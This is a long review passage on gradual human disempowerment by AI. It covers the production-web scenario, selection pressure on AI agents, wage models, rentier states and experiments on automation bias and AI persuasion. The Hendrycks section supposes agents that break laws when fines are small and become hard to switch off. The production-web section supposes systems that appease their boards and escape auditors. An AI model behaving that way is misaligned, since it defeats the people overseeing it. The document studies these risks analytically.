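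*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale risks from AI by who is accountable for the harm. Its "production web" is a fictional example of harm for which nobody is accountable. The paper compares it with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes, though people later reversed the damage.

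The story begins with software that helps managers and soon does most of their work. Companies that keep human workers cannot match the prices of fully automated rivals, so nearly all of them automate or close. Automated companies also negotiate faster, so they prefer to deal with one another. In time, companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing supply each other with everything they need. They still sell people cheap goods, but auditors can't follow what they do. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, people depend on them for basic needs. Even successfully shutting the companies down would disrupt the economy for decades.

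When companies prefer fast partners, each one that automates makes human review a greater disadvantage for those that still have it, because a slow partner now delays more deals. This effect is absent in the case of the two lenders. The first company to automate might gain only a little, while the last one with human managers might lose most of its customers.

The ending requires more than competition, because companies have owners who could spend the profits on things people want. Critch and Russell assume that the companies' software has learned a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status by imitating business leaders, and that board members cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Both corporate governance and regulation have to fail. Critch and Russell accept that this is true of regulation, and offer US food and drug rules as a precedent for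 controlling harms too small for any one customer to notice.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies evolutionary theory to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI agents could meet all three conditions because developers build many kinds, base new versions on old ones, and copy the most successful.

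Hendrycks cites the Price equation as the general mathematical statement of this process. Let *z* be a trait, *w* the number of copies that an agent leaves, *w̄* the average number of copies, and *d* the difference in the trait between an agent and its copies. The average of the trait then changes by

[Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* *d*)] / *w̄*.

The covariance term, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term, E(*w* *d*), is the average effect of changes made during copying.

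Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of agents act without human sign-off. Each year users replace each of these agents with an average of 1.2 copies and every other agent with one. The share without sign-off rises to about 12% after one year, 41% after ten and 81% after twenty, although nobody intended to abolish sign-off. But if developers restored sign-off in 15% of the copies of agents that lacked it, the two terms would cancel and the share would stay at 10%. The equation therefore allows either outcome. Hendrycks's conclusion also depends on the claim that competition will weaken such deliberate correction, and he concedes that unprecedented coordination could prevent it.

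Hendrycks expects people to check AI output carefully at first, then remove oversight "in the name of efficiency" after months or years in which the output needs no correction. He also expects selection to favour "selfish" agents, meaning those that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. An agent that breaks the law whenever the fine is smaller than the profit has more options than one that never breaks it. An agent that has become hard to switch off will survive longer than one that is easy to switch off.

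Selection does not always favour such traits. Farmers, for example, have bred cattle to be docile, and users who could recognise a harmful agent would stop copying it. Hendrycks replies that agents which only appear useful will spread too if people know too little to tell the difference, which is close to Christiano's problem of measurement. As evidence that competition already erodes safety, Hendrycks points to the move from chess programs with rules people could inspect to systems that learn in ways their makers do not fully understand. Developers gave up transparency for performance in that case, but this does not show that they would accept systems that acted against them.

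The three accounts make different assumptions:

| | What varies | What competition selects for | What human review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Strategies and behaviours that training tries out | High scores on measurable goals | More understanding than people have |
| Critch and Russell | How far companies have automated | Low prices, speed and automated partners | Higher prices and slower deals |
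| Hendrycks | Agents' goals, abilities and constraints | Traits that lead to more copies | Efficiency, with little visible benefit once errors are rare |

If human review were cheap, the accounts of Critch and Russell and of Hendrycks would be much weaker. A lender could let AI decide most loans while staff checked one in a hundred and kept the power to stop the system, and its costs might be almost the same as those of a lender with no review. Christiano's account would still apply, because review does not help if the reviewer cannot tell a good decision from a bad one. Weak competition would also slow the process, since an electricity company with a regional monopoly can keep its human managers for as long as its regulator allows.

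### Wages on the way to full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what people would earn as machines became able to do more of their work. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task humans can. In their model, all work consists of small tasks that vary in complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and that limit rises over time. Producing goods requires all the tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

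Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of tasks that only people can do, but it also pushes wages down by driving displaced workers into a shrinking set of those tasks. Investment in new machines supports wages, because more output from the automated tasks makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Whether wages rise or fall therefore depends on how fast investment grows relative to automation.

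Let *Φ* be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers) and *L* the amount of labour. Labour stops being scarce once

*K*/*L* ≤ *Φ*/(1 − *Φ*).

Beyond this point, an extra worker adds the same output as an extra unit of capital, so both earn the same. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with *K*/*L* at 4.6 and machines able to do 61% of tasks. If capital did not grow, the economy would reach the threshold when machines could do 82% of tasks, so wages would collapse while 18% of tasks still needed people. With these starting values, the wage would fall from about 1.4 to 0.5 in the model's units, and the return on a unit of capital would roughly triple.

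Capital does grow in the simulations, and the outcome depends on the speed of automation. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages keep rising, and output grows about 2% a year. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse early, but many difficult tasks remain, and wages start to recover around year nine, when investment has caught up.

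Faster automation can help workers up to a point. If some tasks always remain too complex for machines, long-run wages in the model grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 9% wages grow more slowly, and above 18% they eventually collapse. These figures depend on the chosen parameters and are not forecasts. Korinek summarises the scenarios in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) and concludes that economic policy has to be adaptive because the scenarios differ so much.

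The outlook for wages is worse if the model includes a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals. Korinek and Suh give such a resource a 10% weight in production and rerun the business-as-usual scenario. Wages peak after about 10 years and fall to the return on capital after 25, even though some tasks always remain for people.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) looks further ahead, to an economy with AGI and steadily increasing computing power. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and gives producing energy and advancing science as possible examples. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and live performance, is supplementary. In the model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated, but people may still do some supplementary work.

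In the simplest case, all work is bottleneck work. Let *Q* be the economy's computing power, *H* the computing power needed to replace everything people do, and *A* the output from each unit. Total output is then

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*).

Workers together earn *AH*, so their share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). If *H* is 100, labour's share is 50% when *Q* is 100, 10% when *Q* is 900 and 1% when *Q* is 9,900. Workers' total pay is the same in all three cases, and almost all of the growth goes to the computers' owners.

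Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AGI. If they were lower, workers could produce more by moving to a separate zone and working as they had before. This result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two use different starting points. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, an economy with no automation would pay a wage of 0.5, the same as after the collapse. Workers in today's partly automated economy earn more than that, so their wages could fall.

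In *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the same distinction and find it unclear whether workers would gain by moving from partial to full automation. Restrepo's argument is also weaker if people in the separate zone have to compete with the AI economy for land or energy, although he expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

### What the wage models leave out

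Neither model includes government, elections or lobbying. Korinek and Suh's economy has a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so it still receives the returns on capital when wages collapse. The model therefore shows how income divides between labour and capital, but not which people would become poor. Restrepo expects most income to go to the owners of computing power, but does not derive who they would be.

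Two countries could have identical machines and the same 1% share of income going to labour, but differ in whether every citizen owns an equal share of the data centres or a hundred families own all of them. The models describe both countries with the same equations, although ordinary people would have far more influence over production in the first. Even in the second, the hundred families might still be firmly in control of the AI.

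Kulveit and colleagues argue that as wages shrink, households lose influence over what the economy produces. The effect could be large, because labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. A loss of influence over governments would need a separate argument, because the right to vote does not depend on wages.

Leaving out politics also makes the income results less reliable. Restrepo assumes that workers and owners are each paid the value of what they add to production. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could become rich enough to hold overwhelming political power, and that incomes might then no longer be set this way. Workers could then receive less than the model predicts, even if it describes production correctly.

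Restrepo comes closest to the question of control by listing decision-making, policing and national security as possible bottleneck work. If they are bottlenecks, computers would eventually do most of this work. But the model includes decisions only as a quantity of output, like tonnes of steel. It does not represent whether a minister can reject an AI system's decision, which determines whether the minister has lost control.

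A country could also protect incomes by reserving some jobs for people, yet still hand over its decisions to AI. Korinek and Suh suggest reserving the jobs of priests, judges and lawmakers, and find that enough reserved jobs could keep wages growing even after full automation became possible. But a judge who signed every ruling an AI system drafted would support wages just as well as one who decided each case.

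### Would normal business incentives keep people in control?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic measures. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, and they think slow adoption, legal liability and the commercial cost of unreliable systems favour keeping people in control.

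The case for slow adoption rests on a distinction between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and the diffusion of those products, during which people and organisations change how they work. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, points to a big gap between models and products, since testing what a model can do does not show whether the product is useful. Cost can delay adoption too. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of visual tasks that computers could already do. It estimated that human labour would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

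Korinek and Suh's model partly supports this reply, because wages keep rising when automation is slow enough for investment to keep up. Adding a scarce resource to the model reverses that result, and in Restrepo's model a slower transition only postpones the same fall in labour's share. Slow adoption would also delay competitive erosion without removing its cause, the incentive to drop sign-off. In the illustration based on the Price equation, agents without sign-off make up half of the total after 12 years if their copying advantage is 20%, and after 45 years if it is 5%. That 33-year delay would be valuable if governments used it to make rules.

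*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, notes that many people find their framework useful for thinking about the economy but are unconvinced by its views on safety.

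Liability works like the fine in the two-firm example. If a lender has to compensate everyone harmed by an unreviewed decision, and expects to pay more than 4, it will keep review even without a rule requiring it. The Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, cites aviation and self-driving cars as evidence that markets can reward safety when it is clear who caused the harm and who must pay, and social media as evidence that they can fail to when this is unclear.

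This condition limits the argument. The manufacturer of a crashed car is easy to identify, but it would be hard to say which company in the production web had exhausted the drinking water. Liability also deals poorly with a gradual loss of influence, because a voter whose vote matters slightly less each year has no injury to sue over. It works best against identifiable accidents and worst in the version of the example where the harm falls on the public.

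Unreliable AI gives firms a more direct reason to keep review, because they lose money when the AI fails. A system can be right most of the time and still fail unpredictably on tasks it usually does well. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards Science AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper, whose coauthors include Kapoor and Narayanan, that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

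Suppose each lender in the original example would lose 5 a year to errors if it dropped human review. Dropping review would then bring in 9 instead of 14 if the rival kept it, and 1 instead of 6 if the rival dropped it too. Both lenders keep their reviewers because that is more profitable. But if better AI reduces the cost of errors to 3, one lender will drop review, and if the cost falls to 1, both will. Commercial pressure therefore protects human review only while the systems are unreliable enough to need it, and developers are working to make them more reliable. Hendrycks's prediction concerns this later stage, when people stop checking because they seldom find anything wrong.

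Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a reliable tool which does what its owner wants is no threat to control. That is a good answer to the fear of active loss but a weaker one for passive loss. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, a forum post, describes an interview in which Narayanan foresees chief executives handing most or all of a company's big decisions to AI systems. Each executive could still overrule the system, but in a competitive market, one who did so and was wrong would have to explain the loss to shareholders without the excuse of having done the same as everyone else.

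## Historical comparisons and their limits

The wage models leave out government, so they cannot show how a state would treat people whose work and taxes it no longer needed. Historical cases provide a partial test. Several governments have funded themselves from oil revenue for decades, and European rulers once had to bargain with their subjects for the money and soldiers to fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues cite both as evidence that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them.

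### States that live on oil

A rentier state gets its income mainly from rents such as oil revenue, so it depends less on taxing its citizens. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, gave the concept four features: rents dominate the economy, they come from abroad, only a few people work to produce them, and the government receives most of them. In the Arab oil states of the time, oil supplied more than 90% of government revenue but employed no more than 3% of workers.

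These governments collected almost no tax and handed out land, jobs and free or cheap services, some of them excellent. Kuwait's government bought land from notable families at prices that had little to do with its market value. It also allotted every citizen shares in new companies, and people who did not want to buy theirs sold the right to do so. Beblawi thought that citizens who paid virtually no taxes were "far less demanding in terms of political participation".

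Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on rentier states with Beblawi, made the argument from the government's side. He reasoned, in a passage quoted in Gray's *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States*, that a state that taxes its own economy gains when that economy grows, while a state with income from abroad only has to decide who gets the money.

Beblawi's definition of a rentier state counts only rents from abroad, because rents earned at home require a productive domestic economy and a class of people who run it. Under it, taxes on a country's own AI companies would not make the country a rentier state. But if those companies needed hardly any workers, that productive class would be tiny, and there would be less reason to treat the taxes differently from rents from abroad.

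Oil states are a better example of relative than of absolute disempowerment. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and says that most of their citizens "live in abject poverty". That is hard to reconcile with Beblawi's account of the Gulf, where citizens had good services and could usually get a government job, but had little say in politics.

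The Gulf states also provide evidence that being needed does not always bring political influence. Their economies were short of skilled labour and relied on foreigners, who often had to pay a citizen a share of their earnings for permission to practise a trade. These workers had even less political influence than citizens.

Gray objects that rentier states were never as free of their citizens as the early theory implied. They still need the public to tolerate them, and money cannot buy unlimited power to repress people. When Gray wrote, Kuwait had an assertive parliament and Saudi Arabia had almost no democratic institutions, although both depended on oil revenue. (Kuwait's emir suspended the parliament in 2024.) Gulf politics became somewhat more open during the oil boom of the 2000s, contrary to what the theory would predict. One reason was that populations had grown quickly and rulers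 had to find jobs for young people who might otherwise turn against them. Rulers face this pressure only while discontented people can threaten them.

### Does oil weaken democracy?

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, both inside and outside the Middle East. He proposed that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and reward supporters, pays for security forces, and holds back the social changes that usually accompany economic growth.

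Comparing countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) instead follows each country over time, using data that go back as far as 1800. It finds that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and many of its tests suggest that resources helped democracy. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries it examines individually, eight showed the pattern that a "resource curse" would produce, 19 showed the reverse and 26 showed no clear pattern.

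Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that the count of 53 countries has no comparison group. Oil states became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries moved much further toward democracy in the same period.

They also criticise the long time span. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of producers, or five times the rate if only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person count as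 producers.

This timing supports the rentier thesis, which concerns government revenue rather than oil reserves. But Andersen and Ross accept that without better data on when nationalisation happened, they cannot prove it caused the change. The size of the effect also depends on the year they choose for the break. In one of their models, an extra $2,618 of annual oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score, on a scale of 0 to 100, by 1 point over five years if the break comes in 1980 and by 4.7 points, still a modest effect, if it comes in 1984.

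If oil revenue protects authoritarian rulers, losing it should weaken them. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022), Andersen, Hamang and Ross studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Democracy was spreading in much of the world, so that count alone is weak evidence. But after 15 years, democracy scores were also about 9 points out of 100 above the trend among all 36 countries. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests increased and elections became more competitive. Repression declined sharply only after about ten years.

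Andersen and colleagues are cautious about cause and effect, because something else could have happened around the time of each peak. If they are right, citizens can regain influence they lacked for decades. But citizens in these countries regained it as the oil ran down, and there is no obvious reason why AI revenue would run down too.

Whether a country suffers a resource curse seems to depend a great deal on its earlier institutions. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014 and found initial evidence of a curse only when they did not control for existing institutions that promote democracy. Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the curse may exist only at certain times or places, and note that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

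Guyana is a recent test of the resource curse, the idea that oil wealth weakens democracy. ExxonMobil found large oil deposits off its coast in 2015, and oil revenue more than quadrupled the national budget between 2020 and 2025. The ruling party refused for five months to accept its defeat in the 2020 election. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026), which draws on 11 interviews, official documents and data on the country's institutions, attributes the trouble to a winner-take-all political system in an ethnically divided country and to parties with little commitment to democracy, rather than to oil. Disputed elections and ethnic violence were common there long before the oil discovery. However, Guyana has had large oil revenues for only a few years, so slower effects might not have appeared yet.

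*Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* reports that scholars still disagree about whether the curse exists, but that there is substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. Andersen and Ross likewise cite studies in which oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on democracies. The evidence on oil therefore supports the fear that rulers who do not need their citizens' money can avoid giving them power, but it offers much less support for the fear that citizens of an established democracy would lose power they already have.

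### War, taxes and competition between states

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers built their states largely to fight wars, and had to bargain with the people who could supply money and men. Charles I of England, for example, ruled without Parliament for 11 years, until 1640, when he needed it to pay for a war against the Scots. Parliament used the opportunity to limit his powers. Mass armies later gave ordinary people a similar claim on their rulers. In 1918, after years of total war, Britain extended the vote to almost all men and to many women over 30.

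Moore uses the term "fiscal contract" for the general idea that states that depend on broad taxation tend towards accountable and representative government. But Russia's tsars taxed and conscripted serfs for centuries without giving them a vote, and Tilly himself distinguished rulers who bargained with wealthy cities from rulers who relied on force. Subjects gained influence when they could withhold what the ruler needed, which merchants with movable wealth could do more easily than serfs tied to the land. This would also explain why foreign workers in the Gulf had so little influence.

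MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2024) argue in *Anarchy as Architect* that rivalry between states pushes them towards whichever internal structure makes them most competitive, and that technology helps determine which structure that is. On this reasoning, schooling and political rights may have spread partly because industrial economies and mass armies rewarded states that provided them. If AI made states powerful without educated workers or willing soldiers, competition could start to reward a different structure.

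The strength of competitive erosion among states depends on what happens to those that fall behind. In eighteenth-century Europe, they could disappear. Poland, where a single member of parliament could block legislation, lost all its territory to three neighbours between 1772 and 1795. Since 1945, states have rarely conquered whole countries. A state that kept human officials today instead of using faster AI systems might grow poorer than its rivals, or lose influence abroad, and still survive for a long time.

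### Would owning the machines be enough?

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), Beren Millidge disputes the idea that people who lost their wages might keep their power by still owning the companies and the machines. Millidge's example is the English landed aristocracy, which lost its influence despite its wealth.

In 1800 British landowners dominated Parliament and had more money to invest in the new industries than almost anyone else. Three Reform Acts between 1832 and 1884 extended the vote. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, tariffs that had kept grain prices and farm rents high, and from the 1870s onwards cheap imported grain cut rents. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block most laws. Many aristocratic families remained rich throughout this period, especially those whose land contained coal or was in cities.

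The example shows that wealth does not guarantee lasting influence, but like Barnett's comparison with the aristocracy, it is weaker as a forecast, because the aristocrats lost out to other people. Manufacturers had fortunes of their own, and workers could strike, riot and eventually vote. AI systems that owned nothing and followed instructions would put no such pressure on their owners. Landowners also held much of their wealth in one declining asset, whereas a pension fund today can own a small part of every large listed company.

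A population living on shares more closely resembles Beblawi's rentiers, who receive part of what an economy produces without helping to produce it. The population's shares, like Kuwaiti citizenship, would be worth something only while a government honoured them, so ownership would not by itself keep people in control of the state.

Owning capital also differs from making decisions about it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might profit from owning capital while their role in economic decisions shrinks. Nineteenth-century aristocrats often hired professional agents to run their estates, and could dismiss an agent who served them badly because other people could do the job. A shareholder whose company was run entirely by AI could replace one system with another, but might be unable to judge whether either was running the company well.

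### Jedlička's case for resistance

Oil states and aristocrats show how people can lose leverage, but people can also fight to keep it. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) argues that accounts of gradual AI risk leave out this resistance. Its main targets are Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

According to Jedlička, both accounts include reinforcing feedback, in which one harm makes the next more likely, but no feedback that slows the process, such as a protest movement that grows as more people lose their jobs. In both, society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition", although industrial change has often provoked organised revolt.

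Jedlička attributes this to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. A milder version accepts that society influences technology but still gives technology the leading role. Jedlička argues against both with an image from Alex Roland's book *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Political decisions can settle a technology's course for a long time. In 1846, the British Parliament ended a struggle between railway companies by choosing a standard width of track.

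Expectations could change the course of AI even before it has the effects people fear. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will take most jobs could lead to strikes or bans before it has taken many. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for cases where the expectation of a technological threshold changes society enough to redirect the technology. Warnings about disempowerment might therefore help to prevent it.

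Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence. Personal experience could strengthen both sides, as some people would grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others would feel that AI systems restricted their freedom and would rebel. The result would also differ between the European Union, China and the United States because their laws and institutions differ. Jedlička sees early resistance in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI training data and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, and suggests that skilled professionals may organise more effectively than workers displaced in the past.

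The complaint about feedback is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, because they discuss strikes and revolution, though they expect AI to weaken both. Jedlička notes their passage on automated security forces but considers it peripheral.

Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, because strikes and protests would achieve less after automation than before it. The idea of a social singularity is a reason to expect early resistance, since people may act on what they expect to happen. But it does not show how many people would resist or whether they would succeed.

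Jedlička concedes that governments might suppress an uprising and emerge stronger, that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that the loyalists could speed up the loss of control by defending the systems they depend on. Societies have often corrected their course before, but Jedlička warns of survivorship bias, since only societies that escaped disaster can take reassurance from their history. The critique makes a smooth, unopposed decline less plausible but leaves open how the conflict would end.

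### When societies restrained a technology

Two of Jedlička's examples had different outcomes. From 1811 the Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines that threatened their livelihoods. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of troops, and the machines stayed in use. In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, farm workers destroyed threshing machines, and the courts transported hundreds of the rioters to Australia. Jedlička describes the direct impact of both movements as often short-lived, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose book on the Swing Riots Jedlička cites, judged that the threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Many farmers had gained little from them, because winter labour was cheap and local taxes had to support the unemployed anyway. Textile machines saved their owners much more money, so those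 owners had more reason to defend them.

Governments have also agreed to restrict profitable products. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 led countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Relatively few companies made these chemicals, and substitutes were feasible. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join, which made staying out costly.

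Restraint is harder when a technology promises military power and outsiders cannot check who is using it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but included no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a vast secret programme. Some harms also become clear only when a technology is already deeply entrenched, as Jedlička notes. By the time governments began negotiating over climate change, their economies ran on coal, oil and gas.

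Handing general decision-making to AI looks more like the cases where restraint failed. The gains could be large, millions of organisations would share them, and no substitute that kept people in charge would be as fast. As with the two lenders, people could mistake routine approval for real review. Some narrower uses might be easier to restrain. For example, only a few companies would probably make robotic riot police, and the public could see them on the streets.

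### What an analogy can establish

No earlier technology replaced human judgment in general. Power looms automated weaving, but people still managed the mills, made the laws and commanded the troops that protected the machines. Even the successful restraints on earlier technologies depended on human inspectors, customs officers and judges, whose jobs AI might also take.

Historical cases can still disprove general rules. The English aristocracy is a counterexample to the claim that owners always keep their influence, and the threshing machines are a counterexample to the claim that resistance always fails. Cases can also show that a mechanism has operated somewhere. For example, oil revenue has probably helped autocrats stay in power. But historical cases provide no basis for estimating the probability that AI will disempower people, because there is no known society in which machines did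 most of the work and governing.

The small measured effect of oil is particularly hard to extrapolate because oil reduced governments' need for taxes but left them dependent on human soldiers, police and officials. If taxes and labour each give citizens a separate, limited amount of influence, a state that needed neither might treat them only somewhat worse than an oil state does. But if either is enough to make a ruler listen, ending the need for taxes alone would have little effect, while ending the need for both could be disastrous. The oil studies are compatible with both possibilities, because none of the states they cover had automated its army or civil service.

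Oil states could eventually provide a better test. Several already collect little tax from their citizens, and they may automate policing and administration at different speeds. If citizens lost the most influence where machines replaced officials and police first, that would suggest that human labour had been protecting them. But the rulers most determined to ignore their citizens might also automate first, which could produce the same pattern. Haber and Menaldo raised a similar problem about oil, where earlier differences between countries can look like effects of the resource.

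## Experiments on reliance, persuasion and AI preferences

Experiments assign people to different conditions at random, so that on average the groups differ only in how the researchers treated them. This avoids the main weakness of comparisons between oil states and other countries. Researchers can't run such an experiment on a whole civilisation, but they have tested single steps in the argument for gradual disempowerment, such as whether people correct an AI system's mistakes and whether AI can change their minds.

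### Correcting an AI system's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It matters for passive loss of control because organisations often rely on staff to catch AI errors, and laws on human oversight may require them to do so.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure marked correct or incorrect "according to the AI". The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, so they could choose which ones were wrong. About half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures as wrong, while the rest also had to correct them.

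Participants who had to enter the right figure challenged fewer suggestions and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but that difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for age, attitudes and other characteristics. This extra work could still be harmful where missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. A lender might, for example, make its staff justify in writing every AI decision they overturn but none that they approve. The researchers suggest having different people find and correct errors.

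It made no meaningful difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, or whether the most accurate 10% of participants could earn a bonus. People with more favourable views of AI missed more errors, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the participants had answered the survey about them.

The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of spelling and digit errors but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. This fits Christiano's concern about reviewers who cannot judge what they review.

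The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it cannot show how many mistakes the suggestions caused. It also provides little evidence about reliable systems, and its ten tables contained too many errors to test Hendrycks's prediction about systems that rarely need correcting. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, so a participant who rejected all seven would have scored 57%.

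### Persuasion in a single conversation

People could also lose influence if AI shaped the opinions that guide how they vote and spend. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political subject.

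AI shifted people's opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Ordinary members of the public shifted them by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3, even though they had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. After about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, the debaters reached 9.7, but that improvement could be due to chance.

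The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, and their sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion may depend less on its audience than on whoever builds and deploys the system.

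The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants had also agreed to take part for pay, and the political conversations were long, with a median of 14 minutes.

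### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. The participants, 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

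The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. They moved a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect on the vote could be zero. The open conversation moved the vote by 21 points (interval 17 to 25).

The effect was small partly because basic income seldom came up. The researchers had chosen it because it relates to everyday conversations about work and money, and partway through they added an economics story and suggested topics to create more chances to raise it. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered the argument. Abortion would have offered far fewer chances, since it came up in only 0.04% of conversations.

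The small number of covert arguments does not fully explain the result. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for such arguments received 2.4 times as many as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The arguments were also short. Sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The chatbot that praised social media made attitudes towards it 0.17 standard deviations more favourable, and an effect of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

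The comparison between 1 point and 21 also depends on timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. If the effect faded as it did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, much of the 21-point shift would not have lasted.

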